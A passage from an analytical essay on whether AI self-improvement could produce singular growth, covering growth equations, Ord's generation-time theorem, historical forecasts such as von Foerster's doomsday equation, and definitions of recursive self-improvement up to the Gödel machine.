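All super-exponential growth is singular in the power equation, but not in every equation. For example, if dA/dt = A log A, with the natural logarithm, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. The solution is a double exponential, A₀^(e^t), which is finite at every date. Starting from 2, A is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

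The doubling times explain the difference. Going from 2 to 4 takes 0.69 units of time, from 4 to 8 takes 0.41, and from 8 to 16 takes 0.29. Later, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n. These times shrink to zero, but their total grows without limit. In the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, the third and fourth terms add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and every later group twice as long as the one before. When r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total is finite.

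If A grows at the rate f(A), a gain of dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value A₀ to infinity. In general, growth is singular if f stays positive and this integral is finite. A small difference in f can determine whether growth is singular. Moravec found that A(1 + log A) gives a double exponential without a singularity, while A(1 + log A)² gives a curve that becomes infinite at time 1.

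Kurzweil preferred the equation without a singularity. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, he used the internet as an example. Its value to each person grows only with the logarithm of its size, so its total value to n users grows as n log n. He also found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Kurzweil's illustration gives a formula for the value of a network, but this yields a growth law only if the network also grows in proportion to its value, which is a separate claim. Sandberg raises a related problem with one of Kurzweil's models, which produces a double exponential because it assumes that computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of knowledge. If new knowledge also made those resources grow faster, as one would expect from a theory of accelerating returns, the model would have a singularity.

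### Improvement in steps

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers work in steps. They train a system, use it to help design the next one, and then train that. Ord calls the length of each cycle the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds up in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them.

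In the smooth model with r = 2, k = 1 and A₀ = 1, A becomes infinite after one year. If the gain instead arrives once a year, so that A increases by A² at the end of each year, A reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the first five years. A grows extremely fast, but it can't become infinite in a finite time, because only a finite number of steps fit into that time and each step adds a finite amount.

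A singularity is still possible if the steps become shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions: *A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.*

To see why the two conditions are enough, suppose the generation times add up to four years. Because the gains have no finite total, A passes a trillion after a finite number of steps, and all of these steps finish before the end of year 4. The same reasoning works for any other level, so A passes every level before the end of year 4.

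Both conditions are also necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many steps finish before any given date, so A is finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never exceeds its starting value plus that total, even after infinitely many steps.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits. There is no singularity, because the step times add up to infinity. In the second example, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. The first million steps add a total of about 14, yet A becomes infinite after roughly 101 units of time. Singular growth can therefore be much slower than non-singular growth for a very long time.

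The theorem shows that singular growth is much harder to achieve than the smooth equations suggest. If generations have any minimum length, even a millisecond, singular growth is impossible. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers can push generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines may take decades, and improving the main training run of an AI model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the rest stayed the same.

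Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose A starts at 2 and squares itself every year, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. A doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so its average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but the generation time stays at one year and A never becomes infinite.

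### Solomonoff's doublings

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff developed an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every four years. He reasoned that it would double every two years once artificial computer scientists had as much total capacity as the human ones.

In his first equation, the effective number of computer scientists, c, grows at the rate Rx, where R is annual spending on AI and x is computing power per dollar. In the second, the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to c. Combining them gives dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R, where a is a constant that he set from the four-year doubling time. Because of the squared term, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive level of spending.

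With R = 1, which would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price, the model reaches infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51, so cutting the budget by 99 per cent makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean that the equations are breaking down, so he didn't take this one literally, but he expected growth by a factor of at least 100 in the 11-year case.

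In a simpler and better-known version, AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, even though there are infinitely many doublings. Each step doubles the speed and takes half as long as the one before, which satisfies both of Ord's conditions.

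But building and testing new chips takes some time no matter how fast the designers think. If no doubling can take less than a month, the timetable changes as follows:

| Doubling | Months it takes, no minimum | Finished by month | Months it takes, one-month minimum | Finished by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3rd | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4th | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
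| 5th | 1.5 | 46.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| 6th | 0.75 | 47.25 | 1 | 47.5 |
| 7th | 0.375 | 47.625 | 1 | 48.5 |
| 20th | About two minutes | Just before 48 | 1 | 61.5 |

The two timetables agree for the first five doublings, which take 46.5 months. At the end of year 4, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers in the second are only 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every month, so growth is exponential. It is still startlingly fast, with speed multiplying by 4,096 each year, whereas the first doubling took two years.

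Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion could follow a similar course. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth becomes super-exponential. When generations can't get much shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, provided that each generation still improves A by the same percentage. If each generation added only a fixed amount, growth would become nearly linear instead. Finally, growth slows as A nears a ceiling. This ceiling might be far below any ultimate limit on intelligence, for instance if it comes from a particular type of chip or a shortage of training data.

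### What a short record can reveal

Ord uses an example to show that forecasters who rely on the power equation could wrongly predict a singularity. Suppose that some measure of AI ability, A, grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. These forecasters would conclude that r is above 1 and that A will become infinite at a finite date. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A grows about 310-fold in the first year. In the smooth version, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but finite at every date.

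A longer record would not fully solve the problem, because whether growth is singular depends on what happens at every higher level of A, including levels nobody has reached. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a model in which growth amplifies itself only temporarily. It compares how strongly gains in capability feed further gains with how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Near a limit X, the difficulty rises as β/(X − x), where x is current capability. If the feedback strength is 0.5, β is 1 and X is 10, the ratio of feedback to difficulty is (10 − x)/2, which stays above 1 until x reaches 8 and then falls below it. Someone measuring at x = 5 would correctly find self-amplifying growth but would be wrong to extrapolate it to infinity. A scientific breakthrough could raise X and restart the self-amplification.

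Random fluctuations make the task even harder. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, added noise to the equation with r = 2 and simulated 200 periods. With moderate noise, some runs exploded after about 25 periods and others much later or not at all. In another case, without noise, growth would have reached infinity after 100 periods, but strong noise prevented any explosion within 200. Noise also made some singular growth look exponential. Kendiukhov adds that nobody could mistake exponential growth for singular growth, but this seems doubtful for a short record, because a few months of unusually fast growth could make exponential growth look super-exponential.

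### The choice of measure

All of these models also need a numerical measure of A, and the choice of measure can change the apparent shape of progress. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same improvement is roughly exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the exponent from records of real systems, by checking how much a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up progress. They write that rescaling the test scores does not affect their estimate, but moving the zero point of the scale can change it. If A grows exponentially, with dA/dt = A, the exponent is 1. Adding 1 to every score gives a new measure, B, which grows at the rate B − 1. When A is 1, B is 2, and a 1 per cent rise in B speeds up its growth by 2 per cent. The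 exponent at that point appears to be 2, although the system has not changed. Jafari and colleagues do set a standard zero point, but other choices would be just as reasonable.

Whether A becomes infinite depends much less on the scale. If A grows without limit by some date, so do A + 1 and log A. The exceptions are pairs of measures where one can go to infinity while the other stays finite. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake.

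Suppose a system fails at 1 per cent of its tasks, and its developers cut the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points a month. On average, it completes 100 tasks per failure at first, 200 after five months and 1,000 after nine. After ten months it no longer fails, so the number becomes infinite. Tasks per failure therefore follow the growth equation with r = 2 and reach a mathematical singularity, while reliability rises in a straight line from 99 to 100 per cent. The system has become perfect at one kind of task, but it may be no better than before at anything else.

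A popular measure of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. Ord notes that this "time horizon" behaves rather like a time between failures. If it became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at the sort of computer work in METR's tests, but might still learn more slowly than a human or lack creativity.

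Hutter makes the same point about chess. Perfect play exists in principle, so one can give it a score of 1. If a program's score rises steadily to 1, then 1/(1 − score) goes to infinity, but it would be odd to say that the program has become infinitely intelligent. Intelligence in general may also have a maximum. Legg and Hutter's measure has one, reached by AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run. Infinite intelligence is impossible by definition on that scale, although humans may be very far below the maximum.

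### Whose clock

How fast growth appears also depends on whose clock measures it. Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world, on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no change within their world, but if they can observe the outside world, they see it slow down. If computing speed grows singularly, the inhabitants experience an endless future within a finite time outside, and the outside world appears to them to slow gradually to a halt.

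In Solomonoff's model, each doubling of computer speed takes the AI researchers two years of their own time. Measured in that time, speed grows exponentially at a constant rate forever, and the researchers never reach year 4 of outside time. The singularity appears only when growth is measured in outside time.

People outside the simulated society might not recognise an intelligence explosion either. They would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. Hutter adds that an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. An explosion could therefore occur without anyone, inside or outside, experiencing it as a rise in intelligence.

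This thought experiment requires everything to speed up together, which is unlikely for AI researchers who depend on the physical world. If they thought a thousand times faster while chip factories ran at normal speed, a three-month wait for a new chip would feel like 250 years. The factories would limit how short the generation time could be.

### Infinity as a criterion

Kendiukhov defines a *weak* singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a *strong* singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because people disagree about how to compare machines with humans, and machine intelligence that approaches infinity would pass any threshold they proposed.

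As an illustration, Kendiukhov measured intelligence by processor performance, which he took to double every 18 months, and assumed that humans were 100 times ahead of machines in 2019. With humans as the engineers, machine intelligence grows exponentially and catches up in about 10 years. Once machines do the engineering, r rises to 2, and intelligence in the model becomes infinite 2.2 years later. A gap ten times as large would add only five years. But the result depends heavily on the jump to r = 2, and Kendiukhov treats the date as a lower bound.

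Kendiukhov's argument for the strong definition works only for thresholds on the scale that goes to infinity. For example, a system with an infinite time between failures has passed every threshold for reliability but may have passed none for creativity. A strong singularity therefore guarantees a weak one only if A measures everything people mean by intelligence, and the definition was meant to avoid needing such a measure. Kendiukhov also reads Good as anticipating the strong definition, although Good's use of "explosive" did not require infinity.

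Physical quantities also can't become infinite. Jafari and colleagues show how limits on energy, memory and communication can rule out a singularity. For example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could not erase more than about 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second. That limit is far beyond any existing computer, but it is finite. The strong definition, taken literally, would therefore exclude every real technology, except on measures such as time between failures, where reaching infinity may mean very little.

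Some economists reject any model that reaches infinity. Sandberg describes a paper by Hakenes and Irmen that required a plausible model of knowledge to stay finite at all future dates and to have no beginning in the finite past. In the power equation, only r = 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both requirements. Sandberg objects that no simple model has to hold for all time. Exponential growth can't go on forever either, because even a civilisation that expanded at the speed of light would gain territory only in proportion to the cube of time. Economists use exponential models despite this limit, so reaching infinity at some distant date is no reason to reject a singular model that fits the present.

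Sandberg and Ord both hold that a singular model can be useful up to the point where it breaks down. Newton's theory of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, and astronomers still use it to predict eclipses. The infinity marks where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model similarly suggests that some factor missing from the equation, perhaps a minimum generation time or a shortage of energy, must take over before t*. Sandberg quotes the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who say such singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This reading seems better, but it loses the precision that made the strong definition attractive, because the equation doesn't specify what the new regime will be like or whether anyone would call it a singularity.

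Mathematics is therefore more useful for ruling out claims than for confirming them. If generation time has a firm lower limit, growth cannot be singular, however large the gains. For this reason Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. But no equation can determine which abilities to count, or how much growth would transform human affairs. Kendiukhov concedes that growth curves alone cannot show what level of AI would cause a change of regime. The curve's shape may not be its most important feature. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, the curve would keep its mathematical form, but people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

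## Historical data on information, computing, population and output

Mathematics alone cannot determine the returns exponent. People who expect a singularity have looked for signs of it in the past growth of information technology, population and economic output, and in the spacing of great inventions. One famous forecast based on such a record is a good test of the method because it predicted that growth would become infinite in November 2026.

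### Information and computing

If the internet were part of an intelligence explosion, as the Bitcoin essay holds, we would expect information technology to grow explosively. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, estimated its growth from 1986 to 2007. They drew on more than 1,100 sources and covered 60 kinds of technology, from newsprint and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones. To compare different kinds of information, such as a photograph and a telephone call, they measured both in bits, counted as if the best available compression had removed all redundancy. They measured computing in instructions per second.

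The doubling times below follow from their growth rates, by the formula ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is growth per year.

| World capacity, 1986–2007 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose computing (chips inside other devices) | 86% | 13 months |
| General-purpose computing | 61% | 17 months |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 34 months |
| Storage | 25% | 37 months |
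| Broadcasting | 7% | 10 years |
| For comparison: world economic output | 6% | 12 years |

The output figure appears to include inflation, so the real gap is even wider. But an explosion in the stronger sense requires the growth rates themselves to rise, as they did for computing. The combined capacity of both kinds of computer grew about 31-fold from 1986 to 1993, 80-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 109-fold from 2000 to 2007, or 63, 87 and 95 per cent a year.

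Some of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of computers. If each kind had grown at its own constant rate throughout, growth in the total would still have risen from 78 per cent a year in the first period to 84 per cent in the last, because the faster-growing kind came to dominate. General-purpose machines fell from 41 per cent of the total to 3 per cent. A mixture of exponentials can therefore look super-exponential for decades without any feedback loop, but its growth rate eventually approaches that of its fastest component. The rest of the acceleration probably reflects the arrival of graphics processors, which overtook other embedded chips in the mid-1990s.

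The numbers are also less certain than they look. A year earlier, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) had put the annual growth of general-purpose computing at 58 per cent, three percentage points lower. Over 21 years, that difference changes the total increase from 22,000-fold to 15,000-fold.

Storage capacity is a poor guide to knowledge, since a thousand copies of a film count a thousand times. Hilbert and López compare the world's storage with human DNA, though only to give a sense of scale. A human cell holds about 3 billion pairs of DNA letters, at two bits a pair, and an adult has some 60 trillion cells. That comes to about 45 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), or roughly 145 times what all the world's devices could store in 2007. Yet nearly every cell contains the same sequence, and one copy takes up less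 than a gigabyte.

Later estimates tend to be narrower in scope. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every ten months. This is faster than anything in the table, but joining the two records to show an acceleration would be a mistake, because Epoch AI counted one company's chips during a boom in demand, whereas the older figures average over many technologies, some of which were falling out of use.

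### Kurzweil's milestones

Ray Kurzweil believes that curves like these express a general law, the *law of accelerating returns*. In Sandberg's summary it has four main steps:

1. An evolutionary process uses the methods it has produced at one stage to create the next, so its progress is exponential.
2. As the process becomes more effective, more resources flow into it, and the rate of growth itself rises.
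3. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential.
4. A new method then takes over, and exponential growth continues.

Kurzweil counts biological evolution as one such process and technology as its continuation. The main difficulty is step 4, which requires a replacement to appear every time, whereas the first three steps are compatible with growth that ends. Replacements have often appeared in computing, where transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. But those replacements came from luck or ingenuity, and the law doesn't explain why another must exist.

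In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil illustrated his law of accelerating returns with charts of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. With both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line, and the intervals shortened towards the present. To answer the complaint that he had picked events to suit himself, he also plotted fifteen lists by different compilers, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The events on those lists fell near the same line.

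Almost any list of major events will seem to accelerate toward the present if its compilers know recent history better than ancient history. Suppose someone names five events, from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on a log-log plot whatever the events were. A scholar in 1700 who chose events the same way would have drawn the same line, with the acceleration leading up to 1700. Combining lists from more compilers doesn't remove this bias if they all share it.

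Many of Kurzweil's dates came from Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster who compiled them for a 2002 paper and later became one of Kurzweil's sharper critics. Modis used the spacing of milestones to measure complexity, which works only if all the milestones are equally important. No one has a scale for comparing the importance of the first flowering plants with that of the transistor, so the choice of events largely determines the shape of the curve.

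Modis also objected to the choice of curve. Using much the same data, he fitted both an exponential and a logistic, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. He preferred the logistic and concluded that change had already reached its maximum speed and would slow down.

Exponential growth and the early part of logistic growth are easy to confuse. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and a second starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31, a difference too small to detect given the errors in most historical data. They become easy to tell apart only by about year ten, when they are at 1,024 and 506 and the second has finished half its growth. After fifteen years they are at 32,768 and 970.

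Kurzweil accepts that each method follows an S-curve but expects the next to start before the last one flattens. Modis in effect replies that the whole chain of methods may be a larger S-curve. Early data can't show which of them is right. Modis's own forecast has the same weakness, because fitting a logistic curve before growth slows mostly means guessing the ceiling. The boom in AI chips also hardly looks like change past its peak.

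### The population equation

The most instructive case is world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of it from the time of Christ to 1958. Demographers usually assumed that crowding slows population growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people are different because they communicate, and can act together as if they were a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then have better living conditions and grow even faster.

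Their equation was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / T^0.99

where N is population and T is the number of years left until "doomsday", which the fit placed at 2026.87. This is the growth equation with a returns exponent of almost exactly 2, so it becomes infinite at a finite date. The next doubling always takes about half of the time that remains.

The curve fitted the data well, with a typical error of 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence he could have had, would have got the date right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They had to extend the curve by only another 4 per cent. They predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

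The precise day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the published margin of error was five and a half years either way. For some decades, though, the equation did well:

| Middle of year | Population by the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
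| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

In 1975 the real population was ahead of the forecast. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The equation therefore held up against new data for more than thirty years after publication, then failed completely. The last row comes from JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), which put world population at about 8.3 billion in July 2026. The UN (2024) expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100.

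To see what broke the fit, it helps to look at a later economic model by Michael Kremer, which supplies the mechanism more explicitly. Sandberg sets it out:

1. More people have more ideas, so the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population.
2. Better technology raises output, but income per person stays at subsistence level, because people turn any surplus into more children.
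3. Population therefore grows in step with technology, and its own percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. Its exponent is 2.

Step 2 stopped being true because people had fewer children as they grew richer and spent the additional income on other things. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

In fairness to the 1960 paper, it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the birth rate to a little over two children per family. Rocha, who knew von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek and meant to show how badly past data predict a system that can regulate itself. But von Foerster and colleagues also wrote that such control would be extraordinarily difficult to establish. Most of the control eventually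 came from families' own decisions, with coercive policies in some countries, and no one had to choose a target for the world.

Heylighen, a theorist of the global brain, has tried to defend the general model. Sandberg reports that he interprets the slowdown in population growth as a shift from having many children to investing more in each, which may keep technology accelerating even while population levels off. This may be right, but it changes what the theory forecasts. A model of acceleration that is consistent with both a population explosion and its end gets little support from the population data.

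The long fit was also partly an accident, because von Foerster and colleagues treated two millennia of population growth as one process when there were at least two. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted 1 divided by population, which gives a straight line falling to zero if population follows an equation like von Foerster's. With data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, he found such a line only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700 the line was about a quarter as steep and would have reached zero, meaning an infinite population, in the year 3130. He connects the change with the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

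Yakovenko then fitted a new curve, which peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of rising to infinity. It follows the data closely from 1700 to 2023, but by JIRCAS's figure the world's population passed that peak four years early. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 8.2 billion for the same month. The gap between the curve and the actual population should soon be much larger than the difference between these estimates. The curve falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, when the Census Bureau expects more than 10 billion.

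Official population forecasters start from births, deaths, migration and the ages of people now alive. A curve fitted to population totals ignores that most of the women who will have children in the next twenty years have already been born. Official projections also go wrong. The UN's figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one it gave a decade earlier, but that is an error of only 6 per cent, and the forecasters can trace such errors to particular assumptions about family size.

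### Growth modes in economic output

Economic output is closer to what most people mean by human affairs, and it kept growing after births slowed. Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), described its history as a few periods of steady exponential growth with abrupt changes between them. One version of his model has three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed compared with the mode before |
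|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times as fast |

On this account, farming and industry were singularities, and a third would be the same kind of event. If it brought a similar jump in growth, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson offered this only as a weak suggestion. None of the three growth modes goes to infinity, so his use of "singularity" is unrelated to the mathematical term.

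His account gives a usable test, which is whether the growth rate has risen by a factor of about a hundred in less time than the economy used to take to double. A single decade of good growth would not pass, and neither would a technology that became important while growth continued at the old rate. The internet and Bitcoin therefore fail the test so far. The test also depends relatively little on hindsight, because statisticians publish growth rates every quarter and nobody has to judge which inventions mattered.

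The evidence for a third jump is thin, however. Three growth modes contain only two transitions, which are very few cases from which to infer a law of history. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years also depends on the choice of model, and the world economy has taken more like 15 to 25 years to double in recent decades. With a doubling time of 15 years, the industrial economy would grow 60 times as fast as the farming economy. For most of the record, nobody measured output. Economists estimate it from population and a guess at income per person, so the early output data repeat the population data in another form.

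Those data fit more than one model. Kremer's model fits much the same history as Hanson's, but with a single smooth curve that rises toward infinity, so the growth rate should climb continuously. Hanson's model uses a series of steps in the growth rate, so nothing unusual should happen until the next step, whose date the model predicts only vaguely. The past few decades fit Hanson's model better, since growth in the leading economies has not accelerated. They also fit a third interpretation, in which the Industrial Revolution was a single event and no further step is coming.

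In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked under what conditions fast progress in computing would speed up growth in the whole economy, and looked for signs that would appear beforehand. The main condition is that information can replace other things. If computers become a million times cheaper but people still need cooks, houses and electricians, most spending goes to those scarce things, and slow progress in them holds back total growth. If machines can replace labour generally, capital builds more capital and growth accelerates.

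Nordhaus derived seven tests from this. For instance, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital. The economy passed two tests and failed five. Capital's share was rising, but slowly, and productivity growth was not speeding up. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

His data predate the recent advances in AI. In the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year before. That is about the average since 1947, and at that rate output per hour doubles in 33 years, so the productivity test is still not met. The figure is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which could be well under way inside a few research laboratories before it affected the output of hospitals and building firms.

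In *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that growth accelerated while extra wealth led to more people, some of whom became inventors, and that the acceleration stopped when wealth no longer increased the population. AI might restore this loop by turning money into researchers directly. This is a reason to take a renewed acceleration seriously, but it rests on an argument about how research works, and the historical data would look the same if that argument were wrong.

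### Whether there has to be a break

Hanson looks for a break in the growth rate, and Eden looks for a turning point in history. The physicist Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that such a turning point has to occur.

Chaisson's argument rests on *energy rate density*, the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system every second. The Sun is so heavy that, despite its enormous power, its energy rate density is only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A human brain, which uses 20 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms, has an energy rate density of about 14 watts per kilogram. Chaisson ranks galaxies, living things, societies and aeroplanes by this measure and finds a continuous rise. A superintelligence would be just the next step in that rise.

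Power per kilogram is a doubtful measure of importance. A Bitcoin mining machine that weighs 15 kilograms and draws 3 kilowatts reaches 200 watts per kilogram, fourteen times the figure for a human brain. But Chaisson's objection doesn't depend on this measure. Whether an event counts as a break depends on how closely we look and what we care about. The extinction of the dinosaurs was a minor event in the history of the galaxy but catastrophic for the dinosaurs. Von Neumann spoke of human affairs, and a change could end those as we know them while being quite ordinary on a cosmic scale.

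Chaisson shows that calling a change a discontinuity requires stating a standpoint, and he leaves open whether there will be a discontinuity from our own standpoint. Growth curves don't settle that question either. No date is special on an exponential curve, since the quantity multiplies by the same factor over every interval of a given length. The curve's apparent "knee" moves when the scale of the graph changes. An equation like von Foerster's does single out a date, but the equation must fail at that date.

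Yakovenko, for a different purpose, compares the time population would take to multiply by about 2.7 at its current growth rate with the length of a human life. Ten thousand years ago that time was 2,800 years, and nobody noticed any growth. On his fitted curve it fell to 64 years around 1998, so one person could live through the whole change. As a criterion for a break, this is clear but sets the bar very low, because industrial economies passed it generations ago and human affairs went on.

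Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes the population forecast as a warning about AI, because fast growth in the past does not show that growth will stay fast while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. The warning applies equally to confident forecasts of a slowdown, as Modis's S-curve shows. Both kinds of forecast lack information about whether each step in the feedback loop holds. The 24 population figures used in the 1960 forecast could not have shown that richer people would have fewer children. But French birth rates had been falling since around the end of the eighteenth century, and a demographer who asked how families behave as they grow richer could have found the weak step without drawing a curve. For an intelligence explosion, the corresponding question is whether a better system is also better at designing the next one.

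## Experiments with programs that improve themselves

Some AI programs can now rewrite their own code, so researchers can test whether a better system is also better at designing the next one. They need to define "self-improvement" before they can interpret the results, because the term also covers some ordinary software.

### What counts as self-improvement

Some computer viruses rewrite their own code so that antivirus software no longer recognises them, but their behaviour stays the same. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls this *self-modification*, the lowest of three grades. In *self-improvement*, a program gets better at its task, usually with large gains at first and then smaller and rarer ones. In *recursive self-improvement*, each new version is also better than the original at making improvements.

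Running a program on itself is not enough to count as an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy's example is a compiler that makes other programs run faster. When run on its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster in the first round, 3 per cent faster in the second, and no faster after a few more. The compiler finishes its work sooner, but it still applies the same optimisations.

Yampolskiy also expects a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns, but this is a separate condition. Suppose that in each round a program becomes twice as good at finding improvements, while the remaining improvements become three times as hard to find. The program keeps getting better at improving itself, yet each round gains a third less than the one before. It would be recursively self-improving without causing an explosion.

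A direct test of the criterion is to give the old and new versions the same program to improve, with the same budget, and see which produces the better result. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a looser standard, which is whether a change the system keeps alters how it makes the next improvement. A change could meet that standard and still make the system worse at making improvements.

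A neural network that tunes itself during training is an example of ordinary self-improvement. It adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, but the programmers' rule for adjusting them doesn't change. If the network also tunes the size of its adjustments, it may learn faster for a while, but that gain ends once it has found the best size.

Software that human developers improve is harder to classify, because the developers often use earlier versions of it to build the next one. Yampolskiy calls this "indirect" recursive improvement and hesitates to call it self-improvement, since the developers' own brains stay the same. Ord uses the term much more broadly and includes cases in which humans still do almost all the work. AI development already meets his definition, but one can infer little from this about whether an explosion is likely.

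An AI can design its successor without editing its own files. Little of the original code might remain after several rounds, so the test is whether each successor is a better designer. If a language model designed a superhuman chess program, the process would end there, because the chess program can't design anything. In Yampolskiy's view, buying more memory doesn't count as self-improvement either, though inventing a faster kind of memory would.

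### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program for its task and a formal description of its own code, its hardware and its goal.
2. A proof searcher looks for a proof that some particular rewrite would raise the machine's expected utility, a measure of how well it can expect to achieve its goal.
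3. The rewrite has to beat the alternative of leaving the code alone and searching further, so the machine doesn't accept a small gain when it could expect more by waiting.
4. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

Step 4 makes the design fully recursive, since a better proof searcher would find later rewrites sooner. But according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible version was found until powerful agents based on language models arrived, and later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine no longer required proof.

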